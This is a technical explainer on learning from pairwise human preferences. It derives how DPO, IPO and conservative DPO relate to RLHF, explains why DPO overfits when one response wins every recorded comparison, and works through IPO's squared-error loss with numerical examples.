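# Identity preference optimization, and how offline preference losses relate to Nash equilibria

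## Learning from pairwise preferences up to mid-2023

Identity preference optimization (IPO) fine-tunes a language model directly on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to fix a problem in direct preference optimization (DPO). Their paper first circulated in October 2023, a few months after DPO appeared. They argued that DPO pushes a model to extremes when one answer wins every recorded comparison. Later work found that training a model with the IPO loss on its own fresh outputs can lead to a Nash equilibrium of a game between two models, each scored by how often raters prefer its answers. Both lines of work start from DPO's derivation, which itself rearranges an older two-stage method.

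### Prompts, responses and raters

Preference data consist of comparisons in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, a short explanation and a new deadline, while the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy.

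Raters differ, so the theory treats the choice as random. For a given prompt, the preference probability p(y ≻ y') is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers response y to response y'. If 80 out of 100 raters would choose y, p is 0.8. Datasets rarely contain p itself and usually have only one label per pair. That label is a single random draw, so in this example it has a one in five chance of favouring y'.

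Splits of this kind are common. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, though not always over which response was better. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the experts and the crowdworkers still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats this as a lower bound because unanimous pairs are the easy ones. Annotators also disagree when scoring single responses. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

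A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, called a policy, π. The reference policy πref is the starting model, usually one that has already learned from demonstrations of good answers, and training penalises π for moving away from it. The sampling policy μ is the distribution that produced the two responses in each comparison. In the simplest case μ and πref are the same, but in practice people reuse public datasets whose responses came from some other model, and then the two differ.

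Training can also be offline or online. Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons. Online training draws responses from the current policy, has a person or a model judge them, and updates the policy on those judgments, so the data change as the policy does. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to sort the whole field.

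### The Bradley-Terry model and what it cannot express

No one can measure p for every pair of possible responses, so a method needs some structure that carries over from the pairs it has seen. The usual choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a single number, the reward r(y), and sets

p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

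Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on differences between rewards. Zeng and colleagues motivate the formula by supposing that a rater perceives each reward plus random noise and picks the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the logistic formula.

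The Bradley-Terry assumption is stronger than it looks, because it fixes some preferences once others are known. The log-odds of preferring y to y' equal the difference in their rewards, so the log-odds for a over c must be the sum of those for a over b and b over c. If 70% of raters prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c, the model must predict that about 84% prefer a to c.

The model also cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose three raters rank responses from best to worst as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. A reward function would need r(a) > r(b), r(b) > r(c) and r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. If the three pairs are compared equally often, the best fit makes all the rewards equal and predicts 50% for each of these preferences, when the true rate is 67%.

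Each rater in this example is consistent, and the cycle comes from combining their preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull and then to Condorcet, who formalised it as the voting paradox. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that a single rater can also produce a cycle if different attributes settle different comparisons. For example, accuracy might decide between a and b, and tone between b and c.

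Replacing the logistic curve would not solve the problem either. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward function of any kind can reproduce the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also proved that, when at least three raters draw their rankings at random from a standard model of choice, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This second result concerns very large sets of responses, so it does not establish how often cycles occur among the few answers a good model might plausibly give, which is what would matter to a user.

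### The two-stage method and its closed-form solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method in early 2023, used the Bradley-Terry model in the first of its two stages. Engineers replaced the reference policy's output layer with one that produces a single number, then trained the resulting reward model r to minimise the average of −log σ(r(y) − r(y')) over the dataset, where y is the response preferred to y'. The comparisons could be entirely offline.

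In the second stage they looked for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ πref),

where the expectation runs over responses y from π itself. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ πref) is the average, again over responses from π, of log(π(y)/πref(y)). It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they separate. The regularisation strength τ sets the price of separation. The penalty is there for a reason: the reward model has only seen responses like those in its training data, and a policy that wanders far from them can collect high scores for text that no rater would like. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

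This objective has an exact solution, which was known well before DPO. For one prompt, write both terms as a single sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − τ log(π(y)/πref(y))] = −τ Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (πref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)) ).

The expression πref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

π⋆(y) = πref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

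Substituting this into the sum gives J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the unique maximiser. Its probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/τ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Increasing τ reduces the influence of the rewards and keeps π⋆ closer to the reference policy.

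Nobody could use the formula directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size in Meta's Llama 3, there are more than 10^510 responses of just 100 tokens. So engineers approximated π⋆ with reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to favor the better ones. This is online training with the reward model in place of a rater. It takes a lot of compute, since the policy must keep generating text throughout, and it is hard to get right. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) lists reward hacking, high variance and drifting response length among the problems an engineer has to manage.

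### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the closed-form solution backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, they asked which reward would make a given policy best. Taking logarithms of the formula for π⋆ and rearranging gives

r(y) = τ log(π⋆(y)/πref(y)) + τ log Z.

The awkward Z is still there. But Bradley-Terry only ever uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

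r(y) − r(y') = τ [log(π⋆(y)/πref(y)) − log(π⋆(y')/πref(y'))].

The bracket is the log-ratio gap, h(y, y'). It measures how much more the policy favours y over y' than the reference policy does, in log-odds. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes p(y ≻ y') = σ(τ h(y, y')), with no reward in it at all. What remains is to replace the unknown π⋆ by the policy in training and fit it by maximum likelihood, just as engineers had fitted the reward model. The DPO loss for a pair in which y won is

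−log σ(τ h(y, y')),

averaged over the dataset. Computing it takes the probabilities of two existing responses under two models. Nothing has to generate text during training, and the policy serves as its own reward model, with τ log(π(y)/πref(y)) as the implied reward.

The gradient has one term that pushes the winner's log-probability up and another that pushes the loser's down, both with a weight proportional to σ(−τh). That weight is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the policy gets it right. The weight appears to matter in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues trained with a simpler loss that pushed winners up and losers down without it, the summaries degenerated into one word repeated for lines. Even with the weight, a step can leave the winner less probable than before, as Gopalan and colleagues report from earlier studies. The loss depends only on the gap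 between the two responses, so it can still fall if the loser's probability drops further.

### One pair in numbers

In the example of the student's email, the reference policy might give the apology a probability of 0.02 and the rude answer 0.04, with τ = 1. (Whole responses have far smaller probabilities, but only ratios affect the loss.) Training starts from the reference policy, so h = 0, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Some steps later, the policy gives the apology 0.03 and the rude answer 0.02. The apology's probability has risen by a factor of 1.5 and the rude answer's has halved, so h = log 1.5 − log 0.5 = log 3, about 1.10. The predicted preference is now σ(1.10) = 0.75, and the loss on a pair where the apology was preferred has fallen to 0.288.

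The trained policy depends on how often raters prefer each response. If 80% prefer the apology and the dataset holds many labels for this pair, the average loss is −0.8 log σ(h) − 0.2 log σ(−h), which is lowest when σ(h) = 0.8, or h = log 4. The odds in favour of the apology rise from the reference value of 1:2 to 2:1. The two-stage method gives the same result, because the reward model learns a reward difference of log 4 and the closed-form solution multiplies the reference odds by exp(log 4) = 4.

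The result is very sensitive to τ. At τ = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, σ(τh) = 0.8 requires h = 10 log 4, so the odds must shift by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. The setting is usable because this shift is only about 15% per token when spread over a response of 100 tokens. However, a mild majority among raters still becomes a near-certain choice by the policy.

### What DPO promised, and on what conditions

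By mid-2023, the argument for DPO was that it reaches the same optimum as the two-stage method with much less computation. Rafailov and colleagues supported this with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

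These margins are modest, and they don't test the theorem that DPO and PPO have the same optimum. The two methods should tie if both reach it, so a gap means that at least one fell short. The clearest sign that PPO fell short comes from a test on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO obtained more reward for the same divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO had access to that classifier. The dialogue experiment provided no real comparison with PPO, because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base version of Pythia-2.8B, the pre-trained model from which they had started their own DPO training.

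The equivalence is a mathematical result that holds when the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, τ is positive, and the policy can represent any distribution over responses. It also requires enough data to determine the preference probabilities and an optimiser that finds the true minimum.

Real models most plainly break the condition that the policy can take any shape, because a network with finitely many parameters cannot adjust each response independently. Gopalan and colleagues built a small example in which DPO fails for this reason. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter that can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. Most comparisons in the data are between the first and third responses. DPO fits them by raising the probability of the first response, which lowers that of the second, the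 best one, and the average reward ends up below where it began. This happens even though the labels follow Bradley-Terry perfectly and are unlimited in number. Reinforcement learning on the true reward would have moved the parameter the other way.

DPO can also have the advantage. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods assuming infinite data and exact optimisation. If the policy cannot represent the optimum but the reward model can represent the true reward, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method. With finite data, they found that a reward model can help even when both models are adequate. When the reward depends on only a few of many features, a reward model can exploit that and needs far fewer comparisons.

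Rafailov and colleagues derived the equivalence for preferences that follow Bradley-Terry. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues later showed that the two methods agree for any preferences, provided that some finite set of rewards minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. This agreement is less of a merit than it sounds, since on the three-rater cycle both methods find equal rewards and return the reference policy unchanged. The argument for IPO starts from a common case where the finite-reward condition fails, which is when one response has won all of its recorded comparisons.

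## October 2023: the ΨPO family and the overfitting argument

The two-stage method makes two approximations: that a single reward per response can replace pairwise preferences, and that a reward model trained on old responses can score the policy's new ones. DPO avoids only the second. To avoid both, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote an objective directly in terms of the preference probability p.

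### The objective and its optimum

Take any function Ψ (the Greek letter psi) that turns a probability into a real number and never decreases. The ΨPO objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − τ KL(π ‖ πref),

where y comes from π and y' comes from the sampling policy μ. The policy earns more for responses that raters tend to prefer to those from μ, and it pays the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. The shape of Ψ sets how much an extra percentage point of preference is worth at each level.

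The opponent y' does not depend on π, so one can average over it first. Let

g(y) = E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))], with y' drawn from μ.

The objective is now E[g(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ πref), which is the two-stage objective with g in place of the reward. The algebra that solved the one solves the other:

π⋆(y) = πref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one.

So ΨPO still gives every response a single score, g, but it averages actual preference probabilities without assuming that they follow a Bradley-Terry curve. Because g depends on μ, a response's score can change when the mix of responses it is compared with changes. The objective also doesn't resolve cycles. If the three responses in the three-rater cycle are equally likely under μ, they all get the same g whatever Ψ is, and the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's ranking of them.

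### The log-odds case

To connect ΨPO with the existing methods, set Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds or logit of q. If Bradley-Terry holds, the logit undoes the σ in its formula, so Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) = r(y) − r(y'), and averaging over y' gives

g(y) = r(y) − E[r(y')].

The last term is the same for every y, so Z absorbs it. The remaining expression is the optimum of both the two-stage method and DPO, so all three objectives have the same solution.

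RLHF and DPO yield the same optimal policy even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimiser (Proposition 4 in the paper). Each reward function has an optimal policy, and the DPO loss of that policy equals the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward, because the normalising constant Z cancels. Every policy that gives all responses positive probability is optimal for some reward. If such a policy had a lower DPO loss than the RLHF policy, it would be optimal for a reward with a lower Bradley-Terry loss than the minimiser, which is impossible.

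The logit version of ΨPO has no such protection. Suppose 70% of raters prefer c to a, 70% prefer c to b, and 99% prefer a to b. Let the reference and sampling policies be uniform, with τ = 1. A Bradley-Terry model cannot fit these preferences exactly. Its best fit gives c a reward about 0.17 higher than a's, so DPO and the two-stage method both make c about 1.2 times as likely as a. The logit objective instead averages log-odds. The 99% preference adds 4.6 to a's total before averaging, which makes a about twice as likely as c, even though most raters prefer c to a.

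Conclusions about DPO drawn from the ΨPO formula are therefore reliable only where Bradley-Terry holds. This limitation mostly doesn't affect the overfitting argument, because the argument needs only two responses, and the difference between their rewards can match any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1.

### A response that always wins

The argument starts from the steepness of the logit near 0 and 1. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the log-odds by about 0.41. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.9933 has about the same effect, though hardly any raters have changed their preference. At p = 1 the logit is infinite.

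With two responses, DPO's loss is minimized at a log-ratio gap of h = log(p/(1 − p))/τ, so DPO multiplies the reference odds in favour of y by (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ). The table gives this factor for a moderate and a very large penalty τ.

| Share of raters preferring y | Log-odds | Factor at τ = 1 | Factor at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99 | 1.58 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 9,999 | 2.51 |
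| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At τ = 10, the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy for preference probabilities up to 99.99%. At 100%, the optimal policy gives the losing response probability zero at every τ, so the penalty has no effect on the optimum.

The same conclusion follows directly from the DPO loss, without ΨPO. If y won every comparison, the loss is −log σ(τh), which falls as h grows and has no minimum. Because τ only multiplies h, the loss has no separate KL penalty term to limit h.

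In the original objective, the penalty for leaving the reference policy is limited. A policy that always gives the student the apologetic email, which had a reference probability of 0.02, has a divergence of log 50, or about 3.9. Even at τ = 1,000, the penalty is only about 3,900, and an infinite reward outweighs it.

Any bounded Ψ prevents this. Two values of g can then differ by at most Ψ(1) − Ψ(0), so the odds between two responses can shift by at most a factor of exp((Ψ(1) − Ψ(0))/τ). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues chose the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which makes g(y) the average win rate p(y ≻ μ) and gives IPO. The limit is then exp(1/τ), which is about 2.7 at τ = 1 but weakens as τ shrinks, reaching about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

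### Few labels per pair

Few pairs of responses would get the same verdict from every rater, but training uses only the recorded comparisons, and small samples are often unanimous. If 80% of all raters prefer one response, three randomly chosen raters will all pick it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and ten will with probability 0.107. When they do, the recorded frequency is 1, and DPO's optimum on those records gives the other response zero probability, even though 20% of raters prefer it.

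With the usual single label per pair, unanimity is automatic, and whenever that label favours the worse response, DPO's optimum drops the better one.

Having only one label per pair also limits where Proposition 4 applies. The Bradley-Terry loss has no finite minimiser if the responses split into two groups and no member of the second ever beat a member of the first, because widening the gap between the groups' rewards always lowers the loss. Two responses with a single label always split this way, so on a typical dataset the proposition's condition would fail for every prompt if each prompt could have its own rewards.

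### Why a separate reward model might be safer

The two-stage method minimises the same kind of logistic loss, so its ideal rewards are also infinite on the same data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, because engineers regularise it and training ends while the rewards are still finite. Suppose training ends with the reward for y 3 higher than the reward for the other response, a predicted preference of 95%. The second stage then multiplies the odds of y by exp(3/τ), which is 20 at τ = 1 and 1.35 at τ = 10. Because the reward is finite, the penalty can again limit how far the policy moves. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this accidental protection.

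This is plausible as a description of common practice, but the paper offers no experiment on it. The two losses have the same shape, so the claim is also about where training stops. If engineers stopped DPO when its predicted preference reached 95%, the gap would be h = 3/τ and the policy would be the same one. A separate reward model is safer only if people regularise it more heavily, or stop training it sooner, than they do a policy.

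*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) provides some indirect evidence. Its method trains the policy so that τh matches the difference between two rewards from an explicit reward model, which gives each pair its own finite target. It performed about as well as DPO-style methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than both DPO and IPO on biased data. An explicit reward model can evidently help, but a finite target alone cannot explain the gain, because IPO has one too.

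### Three faults under one name

The word "overfitting" covers several problems here, and they have different remedies.

One problem is that the payoff is unbounded. This problem would remain even if someone polled every rater and all of them preferred y. The estimate would then be correct, and dropping y' might be sensible, but an engineer who set a high τ to keep the policy near the reference policy would still get a policy far from it. A bounded Ψ solves this problem completely.

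A policy that fits noisy preference estimates is overfitting in the ordinary sense, because it learns the accidents of a small sample. A bounded Ψ limits the damage from a misleading label but does not identify which labels are misleading. With one label per pair, IPO cannot distinguish a 60% preference from a 99% one. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) makes this criticism, noting that IPO sets the same target, τh = 1/2, for every pair. The target is too high for close calls and too low for clear ones.

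The small-sample argument also assumes that each pair has its own parameters, but a language model shares its parameters across prompts. Labels on a hundred similar emails therefore act partly as repeated labels on one email. If 80 favour the apology, 20 favour the rude answer and the model cannot tell the cases apart, DPO's best gap is the correct (log 4)/τ. The gap grows beyond this only to the extent that the model can memorise individual pairs. Large models can do that, especially over several passes through the data, but how much they do so is an empirical question that the two-response argument does not settle.

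Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the overfitting to the Bradley-Terry assumption, and later papers repeat the diagnosis. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), for example, attributes DPO's over-optimisation to that assumption. This diagnosis conflates using the wrong preference model with overfitting to a small sample. Even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with p = 0.8, three labels can still produce an infinite reward gap if they all agree. Finite rewards are also possible when preferences violate the assumption badly, as in the three-rater cycle. The assumption is responsible only in the sense that no finite rewards can represent a preference of exactly 1. A better model of human choice would not help if it also needed infinite scores to fit a unanimous sample.

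### Conservative DPO

If the infinite target is the problem, there is a simpler repair than a new objective. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, described it in a 2023 note called *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. His conservative DPO assumes that each label is wrong with some probability ε below one half. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, restate the loss for a pair in which y won:

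−(1 − ε) log σ(τh) − ε log σ(−τh).

This is ordinary DPO on a label split between the two responses, a technique known as label smoothing. The derivative with respect to τh is σ(τh) − (1 − ε). It is negative while the predicted preference is below 1 − ε and positive above it, so the loss has a single minimum, where σ(τh) = 1 − ε. The target gap is

h = log((1 − ε)/ε) / τ.

With ε = 0.1, the policy multiplies the odds by 9 at τ = 1 and by about 1.25 at τ = 10. The penalty controls the policy again, although Ψ is still the logit and only the label has changed. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used open-source tool, lists both this loss and IPO as options and gives a range of 0 to 0.5 for ε. At ε = 0.5, the target gap is zero and the policy stays at the reference.

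Asadi and colleagues conclude that IPO keeps its penalty "merely because it employs soft classification labels". Arithmetic on a single pair supports this. IPO's target is h = 1/(2τ), and conservative DPO has the same target when log((1 − ε)/ε) = 1/2, which gives ε ≈ 0.38. In this sense, IPO treats every label as if it had a 62% chance of being right.

IPO and conservative DPO still nearly match when the labels disagree. If 80% of a pair's labels favour y, IPO's best gap is 0.3/τ, and conservative DPO with ε = 0.38 gives 0.296/τ. Away from the target, the gradient of IPO's squared error keeps growing with distance, while that of the logistic loss levels off. The two methods also differ in principle once there are more than two responses, which is a better argument for IPO than overfitting is. Conservative DPO still fits a Bradley-Terry model, to softened preferences, whereas IPO's optimum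 follows average win rates and needs no such model.

Comparing methods at equal τ can therefore also be misleading. At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5 for IPO and about 29 for conservative DPO with ε = 0.05. IPO would need τ ≈ 0.017 to match conservative DPO's target.

Smoothing softens every preference, including those that are well measured. With unlimited labels at 80% and ε = 0.1, conservative DPO fits a preference of 0.74. If the labels already contain errors, the recorded frequencies are already too close to one half, and smoothing moves the fit closer still. Smoothing guards against extreme gaps, but it does not recover the preferences that raters would have expressed without errors.

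### Noise and early stopping in practice

Contradictory labels can have the same effect as label smoothing. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) showed that randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels gives ordinary DPO the same finite target as conservative DPO, because the average loss is the same. When they trained at τ = 0.1 with 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels flipped, the final margins (the log-odds of the winner over the loser) were 1,041, 114, 97 and 64, so flipping 5% of the labels cut the margin by about nine tenths.

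This makes the overfitting argument weaker for human data, where contradictions are common, as Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers showed. The argument is stronger for clean labels, such as those from a program that checks answers, and for models that have memorised the contradictions one by one.

Engineers can also stop training early, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge. For a single pair with clean labels and a reference policy that is indifferent between the two responses, Xu and colleagues solved the equation for how DPO's gap grows with training time t. After a while,

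h ≈ log(τ²t) / τ.

The gap never stops growing, but its growth slows, with each doubling of training time adding about 0.69/τ. The regularisation strength τ therefore still matters at any finite stopping point, which weakens the claim that DPO ignores it. But the gap also depends on the length of training and the learning rate, so τ alone does not determine how far the policy ends up from the reference.

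Stopping training after an ordinary number of steps may not keep DPO's margins small. In a 2,000-step run with Qwen3-8B and τ = 0.1, DPO's margin reached 1,540, while IPO's stayed near its target of 5. On six other models, DPO's margins ended between 204 and 629. DPO's margins are far larger than the single-pair formula predicts because thousands of pairs share the same parameters. The theory roughly matches the shape of the curve but needs a fitted correction for its size.

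A huge margin does not prove that a model is worse, though. Xu and colleagues also trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with conservative DPO and tested them on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check. The models' average score was about one point lower than with ordinary DPO. The paper's explanation is that the reference policy already limits the margin, which is hard to reconcile with its own finding that nothing limits the margin on clean data.

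### What a finite target costs

A target that limits how far the policy moves can also stop it before the better response becomes the more likely one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is measured from the reference policy, so it must be large enough to overcome any lead that policy gives the worse response. Suppose the reference policy makes the worse response 1,000 times as likely as the better one, a lead of 6.9 in log-odds, or only about 7% per token over 100 tokens. At τ = 0.1, IPO closes 5 of the 6.9 and reaches zero loss on the pair while the worse response is still about seven times as likely. Conservative DPO has the same weakness whenever its target is smaller than the worse response's lead.

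The target can also move a policy that already matches the raters' preferences. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, proved under mild assumptions that for a class of losses including DPO and IPO, improving the policy on prompts where the reference is poor must make it worse on prompts where the reference was already ideal. Suppose the reference policy gives y odds of 4:1 over the alternative, and 80% of raters prefer y, which is the same ratio. With plenty of labels and τ = 1, DPO moves the odds to 16:1 and IPO moves them to about 5.4:1, because both losses apply the preference on top of what the reference policy had already learned. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure because their ideal policy reproduces the raters' proportions. Under the KL-penalised objective, the reference policy is instead a starting point, and any preference among raters is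 a reason to move away from it.

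## October 2023: how IPO turns its objective into a regression

IPO's target gap of 1/(2τ) comes from a derivation that starts with average win rates. With the identity as Ψ, the objective is to maximise

E[p(y ≻ μ)] − τ KL(π ‖ πref),

where y comes from the policy π. An engineer could pursue this with the two-stage method, by training a model to predict each response's average win rate and then using the prediction as the reward in reinforcement learning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted to do without the extra model and the reinforcement learning, as DPO had, and to learn from the recorded comparisons alone.

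### From the optimum to a squared error

The optimum has the same form as for every other Ψ, with the average win rate as the score:

π⋆(y) = πref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ) / Z.

As in DPO's derivation, Z cancels between two responses to the same prompt, which leaves the log-ratio gap of the optimal policy:

h⋆(y, y') = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)] / τ.

Suppose y beats a random response from μ 70% of the time and y' does so 50% of the time. The optimal gap is then 0.2/τ. At τ = 0.1 the gap is 2, so the odds of y against y' are about 7.4 times what they were under the reference policy.

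DPO's derivation puts the log-ratio gap into the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The derivation of IPO instead treats the equation for h⋆ as something to fit by least squares. For any policy, h(y, y') is a number that one can compute from the policy and the reference model, so one can measure how far it is from the right-hand side and square the error:

L(π) = E[ ( h(y, y') − [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/τ )² ],

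where y and y' are independent draws from μ. This loss is never negative and it is zero at π⋆, so π⋆ minimises it.

The loss can be written more simply as a variance. Let s(y) = log(π(y)/πref(y)) be the log-ratio of a single response, so that h(y, y') = s(y) − s(y'). The average squared difference between two independent draws of any quantity is twice its variance, so L(π) is twice the variance of s(y) − p(y ≻ μ)/τ over responses y from μ. The loss is zero when s(y) is a straight-line function of the average win rate p(y ≻ μ) with slope 1/τ. The intercept is −log Z, which never has to be computed.

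The original penalty, KL(π ‖ πref), is the mean of the log-ratio over responses from the policy. The regression instead penalises the spread of the log-ratio over responses from μ. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) similarly notes that when the responses come from the reference policy, IPO penalises the variance of the log-ratio, while the paper's own method penalises its mean. If the policy can represent any distribution, the original objective and the regression have the same optimum, so the difference between their penalties doesn't matter. But a network that cannot reach π⋆ must have errors on some responses, and the regression gives little weight to errors on responses that μ rarely produces, even if the trained policy produces them often.

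### One label in place of two win rates

The loss L(π) still contains p(y ≻ μ), which nobody knows. To estimate it for one response, someone would have to compare that response with many others from μ, and most datasets use each response only once. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replaced the difference between the two win rates with the label of the one comparison on record. Let I(y, y') be 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y'. The new loss is

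E[ ( h(y, y') − I(y, y')/τ )² ].

This at first looks like the wrong target, because the average label for a given pair is p(y ≻ y'), which generally differs from p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ). Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under μ, and 80% of raters prefer y. The average win rates are 0.65 for y and 0.35 for y', because each response is compared with a copy of itself half the time, and that counts as a win rate of 0.5. The difference is 0.3, but the average label is 0.8.

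In this case, sampling the pair in both orders fixes the problem. Independent draws produce (y', y) as often as (y, y'), and in the reversed order the average label is 0.2. Reversing the pair also changes the sign of h, so the same gap must fit 0.8/τ in one order and −0.2/τ in the other. The least-squares fit is the midpoint, 0.3/τ.

With more responses, the targets for individual pairs can still be wrong, but the errors cancel in the total. Proposition 3 in the paper establishes that the two losses differ only by a constant that does not depend on π. To prove it, expand both squares. The h² terms are identical, and the squared targets don't involve the policy, so only the products of h with the targets need to match:

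E[h(y, y') I(y, y')] = E[h(y, y') (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ))].

Start with the left side and split h into s(y) − s(y'). If y is held fixed, y' is still a random draw from μ, so the average label is p(y ≻ μ). If y' is held fixed instead, the average label is the chance that a random y beats it, which is 1 − p(y' ≻ μ). The left side is therefore

E[s(y) p(y ≻ μ)] − E[s(y') (1 − p(y' ≻ μ))] = E[s(y) (2p(y ≻ μ) − 1)],

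where the last step uses the fact that y and y' have the same distribution.

On the right side, the products that involve a single response add up to 2E[s(y) p(y ≻ μ)]. The two responses are drawn independently, so the products that mix them factorise and add up to −2E[s(y)] E[p(y ≻ μ)]. The average win rate of μ against itself, E[p(y ≻ μ)], is one half, so this second sum equals −E[s(y)] and the two sides agree.

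The proof relies on two independent draws from the same μ and on p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1. The last condition fails if raters can declare a tie and the dataset records it as a loss for both responses. Counting a tie as half a win for each response restores the condition.

This step also gives a second reason for choosing the identity, besides its boundedness. A label has only two possible values, so the average of any function of it is a straight-line function of p. One label can therefore provide an unbiased estimate of p, but not of a curved Ψ(p) such as the logit. Another bounded Ψ would also have kept the penalty effective, but training with it would have required a separate estimate of p.

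### The loss for one recorded comparison

Suppose a record lists a winner yw and a loser yl. It supplies two examples for the regression: the pair (yw, yl) with label 1 and the pair (yl, yw) with label 0. Using both reduces the variance of the estimated loss. With h short for h(yw, yl), their average is

½ [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The constant has no effect on training, which leaves the IPO loss:

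(h(yw, yl) − 1/(2τ))².

The target is halfway between 1/τ, for the pair in winning order, and 0, for the reversed pair.

In the student's email example, the reference odds of the apology against the rude answer are 1:2. With one label favouring the apology and τ = 1, the target is 0.5. Reaching it multiplies the odds by 1.65, which still leaves the rude answer slightly more likely. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5 and the odds become about 74:1.

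The conference version of the paper multiplies the loss by τ, while the revision of November 2023 does not. The factor does not move the minimum, but it scales the gradient. At the start of training, when h = 0, the slope of the unscaled loss with respect to h is −1/τ, while DPO's is −τ/2. At τ = 0.1, the slopes are −10 and −0.05. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate tuned for DPO would therefore produce first steps 200 times as large under IPO. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, cancel most of this difference.

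Proposition 3 is about the average over many draws. With one comparison per prompt, the regression can recover win rates only to the extent that the network treats similar prompts alike.

### Pairs drawn in other ways

In many datasets, the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. A common method is to sample several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model, and keep the best and the worst as the pair. Without independence, the single label can no longer replace the difference in win rates.

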